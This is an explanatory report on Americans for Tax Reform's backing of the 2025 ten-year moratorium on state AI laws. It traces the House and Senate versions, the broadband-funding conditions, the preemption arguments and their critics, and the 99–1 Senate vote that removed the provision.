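# Americans for Tax Reform and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

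## The group and the proposal it backed

In June 2025 Americans for Tax Reform (ATR), a US advocacy group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, urged the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their artificial intelligence laws. The measure, which both sides called the moratorium, was part of that year's federal budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, then passed the rest of the bill.

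### Americans for Tax Reform

Grover Norquist founded Americans for Tax Reform (ATR) in 1985, at Ronald Reagan's request according to its website, and still leads it. The group's best-known project is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, a written promise by candidates and officeholders to oppose all tax increases. Reagan endorsed it in 1986. DeSmog's profile *Americans for Tax Reform (ATR)* quotes the group as saying the pledge has since become "practically required for Republicans seeking office". This is ATR's own assessment, but Republican committees in both chambers did quote the group to show support for the 2025 bill.

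ATR also works on technology. James Erwin, a member of its staff, runs Digital Liberty, a technology policy group that signs some coalition letters alongside ATR.

Technology companies have given ATR money, though the amounts are not public. In August 2021 the Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* used the companies' voluntary disclosures since 2015 to list 58 organizations that Google, Facebook and Amazon had all funded at some point. The list included ATR and both the Republican and Democratic governors' associations. Grantable's *Americans for Tax Reform*, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, puts grants to ATR at $2.6 million between 2020 and 2024. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group that also lobbied for the moratorium, gave $60,000, about 2 percent of the total. Companies do not file these forms, so a direct gift from Google would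 not appear in them. Neither source links a payment to the moratorium, and a group that opposes regulation in general might well have taken the same position without their money.

ATR supported the whole budget bill, but the tax cuts came first. In May, before the House vote, Norquist called the tax package "a crucial step" in a statement included in the House Ways and Means Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2025). He did not mention AI, but the tax committee was collecting praise for the tax part of the bill. After the Senate passed its version, Americans for Tax Reform's *Key Vote Alert* urged every House member to vote for it. The alert praises the permanent tax cuts at length, along with Medicaid work requirements and the repeal of green energy subsidies. It does not mention AI either, but the bill no longer contained an AI provision, so the omission reveals little about ATR's earlier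 priorities.

ATR wanted the moratorium, but its support for the bill did not depend on it. In a June statement, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the group wrote that AI preemption should pass "in this bill or in the future" if it violated Senate procedure. ATR continued to back the bill after the provision was dropped.

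### Preemption and the Senate's budget rules

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Congress does this expressly when it writes into a statute that states may not enforce certain laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025) classified the moratorium as express preemption in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide to the House text.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions without a real budgetary purpose. A provision breaks the rule if it changes neither federal spending nor federal revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, an adviser on procedure, reviews the text, and senators need 60 votes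 to keep a provision that breaks the rule. If the moratorium broke it, Republicans would need votes from at least seven Democrats to keep it, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech pointed out while the bill was still in the House.

### The House version

On 22 May 2025 the budget bill, named the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, cleared the U.S. House of Representatives by 215 votes to 214. For ten years from enactment, the moratorium in section 43201 would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". It would have blocked enforcement of existing laws without repealing them.

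The definitions are broad. An AI model is a software component that implements AI technology and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part". An automated decision system is any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that produces an output such as a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This would include an ordinary statistical formula used to produce credit scores, even if no one considered it AI.

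Some state laws could still operate:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits and similar procedures so as to help its adoption;
- laws that impose no substantive requirement on AI (on design, documentation, liability or taxes, for example), except where federal law imposes it or a general law applies it equally to comparable non-AI systems;
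- laws that charge no fee or bond, or only a reasonable, cost-based one that treats AI like comparable systems;
- any provision that carries a criminal penalty.

The word "and" joins the exceptions' conditions on a law's purpose, requirements and fees, so on a strict reading a law would have to meet all of them to be exempt. A general consumer protection law would then not be exempt, because it does nothing to speed up the deployment of AI. Frazier and Thierer did not read the text this way and expected such laws to survive.

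The criminal penalty exception was added late. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), the text the committee worked from in May, contains neither that exception nor the words about interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help protect enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

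The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models and improve its cybersecurity. This spending was the justification for putting the moratorium in a budget bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued in committee that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" the money. The link is weak, because nothing in the section made the money depend on what states did, and a state law on hiring software would hardly interfere with a computer upgrade at a federal department.

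### The Senate version

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different text on 5 June. It moved the moratorium into the law behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states federal money for internet networks. Americans for Tax Reform said the House text "was unlikely to survive the Byrd Bath", the nickname for the parliamentarian's review, so Cruz rewrote it to make its budgetary impact "far more substantial".

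ATR described this loosely, because both versions appropriated $500 million. The House version gave the money to a federal department regardless of what states did. The Senate version gave it to BEAD, to pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband, and a state's eligibility depended on its conduct.

TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the full 5 June text. States had to certify that they were complying with the moratorium. The Commerce Department could not commit BEAD money to a noncomplying state and could take back its grants. But the moratorium clause was still a flat prohibition, almost word for word the same as the House's, and it did not exempt states that turned the money down.

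Later in June the committee changed the moratorium to a "temporary pause", still ten years long, that applied only to states and localities receiving BEAD money committed after the bill became law. It also set aside $25 million of the $500 million for a federal agency to negotiate bulk purchasing agreements for AI infrastructure. People familiar with the review told Axios (2025) that this had helped the provision get through. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section* presents the pause as one of two conditions on states that "voluntarily" seek a share. The other is to use the bulk agreements or find terms at least as cost-efficient.

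The parliamentarian ruled in the provision's favor twice. ATR said the first ruling, in June, had cleared "the largest hurdle the provision faced", which turned out to be wrong. On 26 June, Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the revised text might break the rule after all and had advised him to rewrite it. A new text followed on 27 June. The parliamentarian ruled in the provision's favor again after the committee specified that the pause would not apply to all of the existing BEAD money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Cruz declared the issue settled.

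### How much money a state stood to lose

The existing BEAD money mattered far more than the new appropriation. Congress had already provided $42.45 billion. Split evenly among the fifty states, that would be about $850 million each, compared with less than $10 million each from the new appropriation. Accounts of what a state risked differ, largely because they describe different drafts.

The 5 June text let the Commerce Department take back any BEAD grant to a state that broke the moratorium, including grants made from money other than the new $500 million.

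Cruz maintained that the revised June text concerned only an optional program, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* describes it that way. But in *The AI Moratorium*, a June commentary, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found that the take-back clause still applied "clearly and unambiguously" to the whole $42.45 billion. A state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD award. A state that refused the new money was safer, but if the department withdrew the state's old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the pause would apply when the department awarded the money again. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website used Utah's existing $317 million to show how this could happen.

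The Center for American Progress (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*. It added that the Commerce Department, which ran the BEAD program, still held most of the money and could delay a state's final approval until the state agreed to the pause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", but an optional program could do that only if every state opted in.

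The evidence on the 27 June text conflicts. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, judged that the rewrite dealt with nearly all of its concerns about the existing funds but left one doubt about the wording of the new appropriation. Arnold and Bullock (2025), however, wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the problem was still relevant to the text of 30 June. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said that day that the whole $42.45 billion could be at stake, which Cruz denied (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025).

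The think tank's account deserves more weight because it is a concession by an opponent and addresses the rewrite directly. Arnold and Bullock drafted their memo on 26 June and later added a brief note about the newer text. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) likewise says the final condition applied to places seeking part of the $500 million. So the critics were right about the drafts before 27 June, but under the last text a state probably risked only its share of the new money, though the wording was ambiguous enough that someone could sue over it.

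### What each version would have done in Colorado

In 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by placing duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Polis, a Democrat, nonetheless favored a federal moratorium of two to four years to give Congress time to write national rules.

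The House version would have given Colorado no choice and barred it from enforcing the act for ten years. None of the exceptions would have applied, because the act regulates automated decision systems, imposes duties on AI that comparable non-AI systems do not bear, and carries civil penalties. Colorado's general laws against discrimination would still have applied to an employer that used AI, at least on Frazier and Thierer's reading, and legislators could have tried to rewrite the act so that it did not single out AI.

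The Senate text of 5 June would have had the same effect and would also have led to the loss of broadband money. Under the last Senate text, Colorado could have declined the new funds and kept enforcing its act. If it had accepted them, it would have had to suspend enforcement for the length of the pause. A late compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn would have cut the pause to five years.

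The House version was a direct ban, while the Senate version ended up as a funding condition, at least formally. ATR called both of them preemption. In its June statement, it endorsed the committee's "federal preemption of state and local AI regulation" and, a few paragraphs later, described the same measure as a condition on access to BEAD, without limiting this to the new $500 million. The label suited the flat prohibition of 5 June much better than Cruz's optional program, though even there it had some basis for a state that took the money. Bullock and Arnold thought that private companies could probably have sued to stop such a state from enforcing its AI laws, since courts had allowed such suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. They saw a further Byrd rule problem in this, because a company's right to sue is not a term of a grant between the federal government and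 a state.

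## The arguments for a federal ban and the objections to them

ATR made its case in two short texts. In a Washington Times article in September 2024, eight months before the House passed its version of the moratorium, James Erwin asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. ATR's June 2025 statement, published with Norquist's endorsement, applies much of Erwin's reasoning to the moratorium.

Two state measures prompted the article. One was a California bill to make AI developers liable for harmful uses of their models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed soon afterwards. The other was an Illinois law that, according to Erwin, prevented employers "from using AI to make hiring more efficient". This is wrong, because Illinois employers can still let software rank applicants. The law prohibits employers that use predictive software from discriminating against applicants, for example by treating a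 zip code as a stand-in for race, as Hayden (2026) explains in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a survey of state AI laws for the Institute for Family Studies.

### Interstate commerce

Erwin wrote that chatbots such as ChatGPT crossed state lines almost immediately, so AI development is "plainly interstate commerce", which the Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate. Opponents of the moratorium concede much of this. Bullock (2025) agreed in *AI Federalism* that developing the most advanced models is largely an interstate matter and that the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating.

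The power may have limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not forbid states from authorizing sports betting. Some scholars think the ruling also threatens federal bans on state taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). Others think Congress can still give private companies a right to be free of particular state laws. The question is unsettled, but Erwin's premise is probably sound for most commercial uses of AI.

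Norquist went further, arguing that because AI "spans state lines", "regulation must come from the federal government". That does not follow. Electricity also crosses state lines, and Bullock points out that states still license electricians and regulate how deep power lines must lie.

In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, another anti-tax group, told a House subcommittee that Congress should set baselines for risk assessments, documentation and transparency, which affect systems used across state lines. It said that rules on AI in hiring, housing, health care and insurance belong to the states "unless Congress clearly provides otherwise". The group thus concedes that Congress could take over these fields too, but disagrees with ATR about whether it should. The fact that a model was built in California is a poor reason for Congress to take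 over Illinois's rules on hiring in Illinois.

### Fifty different laws

In its statement, ATR warned of "thousands of proposals" in state legislatures and called it "impossible for deployers to comply with a patchwork of 50 state laws". Deployers are businesses that use AI systems.

Most state AI bills never become law. MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. States enacted 144 of them, or 12 percent. In 2024 they enacted 99 of 634. ATR could not have known the final 2025 figures in June, but the 2024 figures already showed that most bills fail.

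Even the number of laws overstates what companies have to do. MultiState found that only 28 of the 144 laws place duties on private developers or deployers. Of the rest, 67 deal with deepfakes, 22 place duties only on public bodies, and 27 impose no duties at all.

An earlier version of the study, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), lists 26 such laws. Ten place duties on developers, and MultiState considers only four of those broad. The best known is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Of the 16 aimed at deployers, 15 are narrow. For example, Nevada bars public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service during a disaster, and California requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person.

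A company could obey all of these at once, and most companies would be subject to few of them. Erwin predicted "contradictory regulations", which would be a much more serious problem, but neither of ATR's texts identifies two state laws that a company could not obey together. Hayden examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found duties specific to developers or deployers in 33, spread over 12 states, so there were not 50 sets of rules.

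The number of laws is an imperfect measure of the burden. One broad law can cost more to comply with than a dozen narrow ones, and the 2025 figures leave out Colorado's AI Act, which passed in 2024. A small company also has to check laws that turn out not to apply to it. The numbers also keep growing. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* cites a tally of more than 1,500 bills under consideration in 2026. The patchwork could therefore become a serious problem, but in mid-2025 compliance was far from impossible.

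### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Both texts cite the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) as a precedent. In that act, the U.S. Congress barred states and localities from taxing internet access, so they could not, for example, add sales tax to a household's monthly internet bill. Congress also barred "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is multiple if two states tax the same transaction without giving credit for what the other collected. It is discriminatory if, say, a book bought online is taxed at a higher rate than the same book in a local shop.

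The ban on taxing internet access originally lasted three years. Congress extended it eight times and made it permanent in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could continue. Seven still did so in 2016, collecting a combined $563 million a year, and their exemption ended in June 2020.

The act also does not cover taxes on net income or property, or charges that pay for 911 services. An internet provider loses the act's protection if it does not offer customers software to block material harmful to minors. The act does not affect any federal or state regulatory proceeding "that is not related to taxation".

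Erwin described the act as a three-year moratorium, later made permanent, on "any state or federal agency imposing taxes or fees on internet service". The dates are right, but the ban does not apply to federal agencies, and the statute's definition of a tax excludes fees for a specific service. A bigger problem for the analogy is that ATR uses the act as a model for blocking state regulation, although one of its clauses expressly left state regulation alone.

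The motives were similar, however. In 1998, Congress also relied on the Commerce Clause and wanted to prevent a patchwork of burdensome state and local taxes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a fuller case for the analogy than ATR did. In *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argued that the tax ban gave a new technology time to spread and that a pause on state AI rules would do the same.

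Wagener calculated that the act had added about $48 billion to GDP in 2014 and more than $8 billion to federal tax receipts, based on a 2014 estimate that state taxes adding 2.5 percent to the price of broadband would have reduced connections by about 5 million. But those 5 million were only 1.2 percent of fixed connections and 1.7 percent of mobile ones. Wagener also credits the act with helping high-speed internet spread from almost no households to over 90 percent of them, though by his own figures nearly all of that growth would have happened without it. The estimate is also hard to apply to AI because, unlike a tax, a rule against discriminatory hiring software does not raise a price by a known amount.

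In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress argued against the analogy between the moratorium and the tax ban. It said the tax law covered one well-defined activity and had an end date, while the moratorium would have affected employment, health care, housing and elections. The point about scope is convincing, but the one about the end date is weaker because the moratorium would also have expired, and the tax ban, though temporary at first, became permanent.

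Congress also planned to use the original three-year moratorium to study internet taxes. The 1998 act created a 19-member commission, with eight members from state and local governments, to conduct the study and report within 18 months. A U.S. Senate report on the bill said policymakers needed time to develop a fair tax policy. The AI moratorium included no such plan, and it would have suspended existing laws that the 1998 approach might have spared.

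Even the narrow tax law has led to litigation. After Chicago extended its 9 percent amusement tax to streaming, an Illinois appeals court ruled in 2019 that streaming was not similar enough to jukeboxes and pinball machines for taxing them differently to count as discrimination. The House version's exception for laws that treat AI like "comparable" systems would have raised the same sort of question about far more laws.

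### Preemption without federal rules

Erwin's article proposed that Congress take sole charge of AI as interstate commerce and then leave it unregulated. Congress did something similar in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services while also reducing federal regulation of them. Bullock accepts that such a policy can be wise, but notes that Congress chose a narrow field it understood well. States kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing.

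In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general objected that the moratorium would block state laws without replacing them. When Republicans tried again in November, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published a similar letter from 36 attorneys general, which called for federal and state governments to work together instead.

"Nothing" is a slight exaggeration. General laws against fraud and discrimination would have survived if Frazier and Thierer read the House version correctly. Some AI laws merely restate these general laws. Utah's, for instance, makes clear that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. The moratorium would have left a gap where states had created new duties. New York and California now require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which a general consumer protection law is unlikely to require.

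Erwin's answer was that Congress could still pass narrow laws as problems arose. The article's example was the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, which Erwin described as a copyright measure. Congress can pass such laws. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* mentions that President Trump signed one against AI-generated revenge porn in May 2025.

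But each such law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, a requirement that the moratorium's supporters hoped to avoid. The Center for American Progress also argued that conflict between jurisdictions often makes Congress act. In the 1990s, courts disagreed about when online platforms were liable for their users' posts, and Congress settled the matter with Section 230. Blocking state AI laws would remove some of that pressure on Congress.

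The National Taxpayers Union Foundation likewise opposed displacing state rules before Congress set federal standards. Erwin's plan makes sense to someone who believes AI needs very few rules of its own, but there is little argument for that belief in either text. By January 2026 Erwin had signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a request for temporary preemption while Congress worked on a national framework.

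### Falling behind

Norquist said the country needed the moratorium "unless the United States wants to fall behind". ATR's statement cites no study to support this. Erwin's article cites a 2018 McKinsey forecast that AI could add $13 trillion to global GDP by 2030. The forecast predates ChatGPT by four years. It gives a reason to care about AI policy, but it estimates worldwide gains and is not evidence that state laws would make the United States lose its lead.

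CCIA estimated that generative AI could improve the federal budget by up to $269 billion over a decade if regulations were consistent across jurisdictions. The estimate assumes that consistency matters but doesn't measure how much inconsistent rules would cost. CCIA also pointed to the European Union, where the Draghi Report blamed differing national rules for some of the bloc's economic weakness. This comparison is more useful, though Europe differs from the United States in many other ways.

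ATR could have made better use of Colorado's example. Governor Polis signed the state's broad AI Act but asked legislators to rework it so that the state "does not hamper development and expansion of new technologies", as Hayden recounts. His worry about the act's effects was also a prediction, because Colorado had not yet begun to enforce it.

Norquist wanted to "keep American companies ahead", which implies that they were already ahead, even though states had passed about a hundred AI laws in 2024 alone. The danger must therefore lie mainly in future laws. Bullock considered this concern legitimate but speculative, since the state laws then in effect did not significantly burden companies. He did see a case for acting early, because premature rules can be hard to undo. The opposite claim is as hard to test as Norquist's. In November, state attorneys general warned that a ban "would put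 us behind" by restricting the states, according to MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025).

### The Republican governors' objection

Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked the Republican leaders of both chambers on 27 June to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. They supported the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of "American AI dominance", so it would have been hard for ATR to dismiss them as opponents of either.

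The governors wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy". They objected that Congress was overriding state laws without a proper public debate and in favor of "as-yet-unwritten regulations". The state laws they cited included an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law on telling people when they are interacting with AI. Their letter treats the moratorium as a flat ban, although the Senate version was by then a condition on funding.

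Some conservative replies did not address the governors' objection. The Committee for Justice wrote that critics who invoked "states' rights" misunderstood federalism, because AI is inherently interstate commerce. This shows that Congress could override the states, but the governors were asking it not to.

Supporters of a ban have a better reply, which is to accept the comparison of states to laboratories but question whether the effects of each experiment stay within the state. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute as saying, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." His example was a California privacy agency's rulemaking on automated decisions, which he said forced companies to redesign products for the whole country.

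Thierer and Frazier developed the argument in R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from closely confined pigs, partly because farmers could raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest as they liked. Thierer and Frazier argue that AI developers have no such choice because even the richest cannot afford to train a model to two standards. One large state's rules would then apply everywhere, as Erwin had warned about California in 2024. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's AI safety law, she boasted that it set the "national standard".

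Thierer and Frazier compare this to the Articles of Confederation, under which states pursued conflicting trade policies. The National Law Review quotes James Madison's complaint that when Massachusetts retaliated against British trade policy, Connecticut opened its ports. For a supporter of small government, this is a strong reply to the governors, because people in Arkansas cannot vote out legislators in Albany and federal preemption might give them more say over the rules they live under.

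The reply works best for laws that change how developers train their models, but many state laws do not. Illinois's hiring law does not apply to employers in Ohio, and a chatbot company can remind minors in California to take a break every three hours, as the state now requires, without training a new model. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance objects in *TPA Comments on AI Action Plan* that online services often cannot tell where a user is. Yet Chicago's streaming tax, which the Illinois court upheld, depends on companies knowing which customers are in Chicago.

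Thierer and Frazier themselves proposed something different from the moratorium. They wanted a federal center to set safety standards for the most advanced models that would replace the rules in California and New York, and they wanted Congress to limit state requirements for AI audits. States would keep their civil rights and consumer protection laws and would still control their own governments' use of AI.

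## How the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1

### The votes the moratorium needed

When the parliamentarian first ruled in the moratorium's favor on the weekend of 21 June, Americans for Tax Reform said the provision had cleared its "largest hurdle". The moratorium no longer needed 60 votes, but senators could still offer amendments to remove it from the bill. Inside Global Tech (2025) warned on 23 June that Democrats and a few Republicans could do so by simple majority.

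Even Vice President JD Vance had predicted that the provision would drop out of the bill, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That gave ATR reason to be relieved, but the 99-to-1 vote was a harder problem.

Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and the independents who caucus with them held 47. If all 47 voted to remove the moratorium and three Republicans joined them, the amendment would fail on a 50–50 tie unless Vice President Vance voted for it. If four Republicans joined them, it would pass 51–49, and Vance could not vote because a vice president votes only to break ties. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded three other amendments that failed 50–50 in the same session, on school vouchers, aviation safety and money for the White House budget office.

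In the last week of June, The Texas Tribune named four Republican senators as the party's fiercest opponents of the moratorium: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Their four votes were exactly enough to remove the provision if every Democrat joined them, and most Democrats seemed ready to. Three more Republicans, John Cornyn, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had voiced concerns.

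The provision also put the rest of the bill at risk. Three Republican senators voted against final passage, so Vance had to break a tie, and a fourth no vote would have defeated the bill. In the House, where the bill had passed by one vote in May, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted yes without noticing the moratorium. She threatened to vote no if the bill returned with it, MeriTalk reported. She might have given way, since a lone holdout against Trump's main bill would have faced enormous pressure, but Republican leaders had few votes to spare if she didn't.

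### How the right divided

Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth sided with ATR. In statements the Senate Commerce Committee collected, Americans for Prosperity warned that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups", and the Club for Growth said California and Colorado should not "regulate AI to death". Within the administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also backed the provision.

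Some conservative opponents objected mainly to federal power. Paul told Privacy Daily (2025) that he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do". Johnson told The Hill that he wanted to "let the states experiment" (reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Greene accused the bill's drafters of "destroying federalism for 10 years".

Others were more worried about the technology companies. Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, attacked the measure on Steve Bannon's show as "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged viewers to call their senators. Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. The Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind Project 2025, made both objections, saying the moratorium would override state efforts to curb "Big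 Tech's worst abuses" and undermine the constitutional role of state legislatures. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats quoted this in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

Adam Thierer, who had proposed a moratorium in 2024, told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" made the difference. He was on the losing side and had no obvious reason to flatter the winners, but his explanation fits Hawley and Davis better than it fits Paul.

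ATR's warning about falling behind did little to settle this dispute. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation said everyone in the conservative movement agreed on the need to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

### Blackburn's objection

Blackburn's main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. Nashville's music industry had championed it. She feared the moratorium would stop Tennessee from enforcing this law and state laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Cruz replied that the text did "not impact in any way the Elvis Act", Privacy Daily (2025) reported on 27 June.

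Unlike Paul, Blackburn did not object to federal preemption in principle. ATR's plan put preemption first, but she wanted Congress to start with its own protections by passing the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and an online privacy law. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), she argued that states can act quickly on a new problem and that Congress can later choose the best of their approaches as a national standard.

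She had been working against the provision for some time. On 18 June she and Maria Cantwell held an online discussion with the attorneys general of their states. A week later she wrote to Majority Leader John Thune to explain her opposition, and Hawley reportedly signed the letter too.

### The compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a new version. It cut the pause from ten years to five but kept the link to broadband money. It also listed kinds of state law that would count as "generally applicable" and so remain in force. These covered:

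- unfair or deceptive business practices;
- children's online safety;
- child sexual abuse material;
- rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

Blackburn said she was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Axios (2025).

The exemption covered a listed law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In an analysis published that evening, Bullock and Arnold argued that this condition probably undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies would bear almost all of its burden. A court could easily call that disproportionate, and the law would then lose its exemption.

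This problem could be avoided only if the condition applied just to the last item on the list, "common law", meaning law that judges develop through their decisions. Bullock and Arnold thought this reading unlikely because a comma separated the condition from the list, which suggested that it covered every item. Applying the condition only to common law would also be odd, because common law applies to everyone and is less likely than a statute to single out AI. Even if a court eventually disagreed with them, a company could sue first and delay the state's law in the meantime.

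The labor federation AFL-CIO considered the new version "dangerously worse" than the old one because the condition reached common law at all, according to a collection of reactions from the Senate Commerce Committee. This concern is more plausible than Bullock and Arnold's reasoning might suggest, because the test was "undue *or* disproportionate". A company could argue that an ordinary negligence claim burdened it unduly even if the same rule applied to everyone else.

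Thierer defended the deal in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that the original text already exempted general laws and the new list only made this clear. Thierer expected states to abuse the exemption by regulating AI "without calling it such". *Reason* reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also thought the new wording better protected the laws Blackburn cared about.

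Thierer's forecast may have been right, but it does not explain what "disproportionate" would mean for a law that mostly concerns AI. A better defense of the wording is that a court might hesitate to read it as naming rights-of-publicity laws but exempting hardly any that deal with AI. Tennessee would still have had to make that argument in court after a company sued, so the wording did not give the ELVIS Act the protection Blackburn wanted.

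### Why the deal collapsed

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, about a day after making it. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". On the Senate floor she again mentioned "problems with the language".

The text had not changed since Blackburn welcomed it, but by then she had heard from many people who disliked it. About 140 mostly left-leaning groups signed a letter saying that its vague standards would let technology companies challenge nearly any state law in court. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that limits online platforms' liability. Bannon said he had phoned Blackburn to urge her to remove the moratorium altogether, TIME reported. She faced both legal criticism and political pressure, so it is hard to tell which changed her mind, though her stated reason matches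 a real flaw in the text.

Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", but that "outside interests" had opposed it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Cruz blamed China, California Governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". Cruz did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

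The deal probably would not have passed easily. Blackburn's support would have reduced the declared Republican opponents from four to three. If every Democrat had also voted to remove the provision, the vote would have tied 50–50 and the moratorium would have survived, but Cruz could not have lost another vote. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, co-sponsored the amendment that finally removed the provision. If she had voted with Hawley, Paul and Johnson, the moratorium would have lost 51–49, though the new terms might have won over one of them.

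### The roll call

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the AI provision. After the deal fell through, Blackburn offered her own, amendment 2814, with Cantwell, Markey and Collins as co-sponsors. It removed the $500 million for AI and broadband along with the moratorium. Cruz withdrew amendment 2602, which contained the compromise, so the Senate never voted on it.

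Senators had been voting on amendments since Monday morning when Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. Voting on Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium began at 4:09, and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted it, with Cruz voting in favor. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) gives the result as 99 yeas to 1 nay.

The only no vote came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced his retirement. Tillis does not appear to have explained the vote publicly. TIME's unnamed source, described as having knowledge of the matter, said it may have been a mistake. This is weak evidence, though the hour of the vote makes a mistake plausible. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported the vote alongside Tillis's remark that retirement gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", but he made that remark on Sunday about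 leaving the Senate, not about AI.

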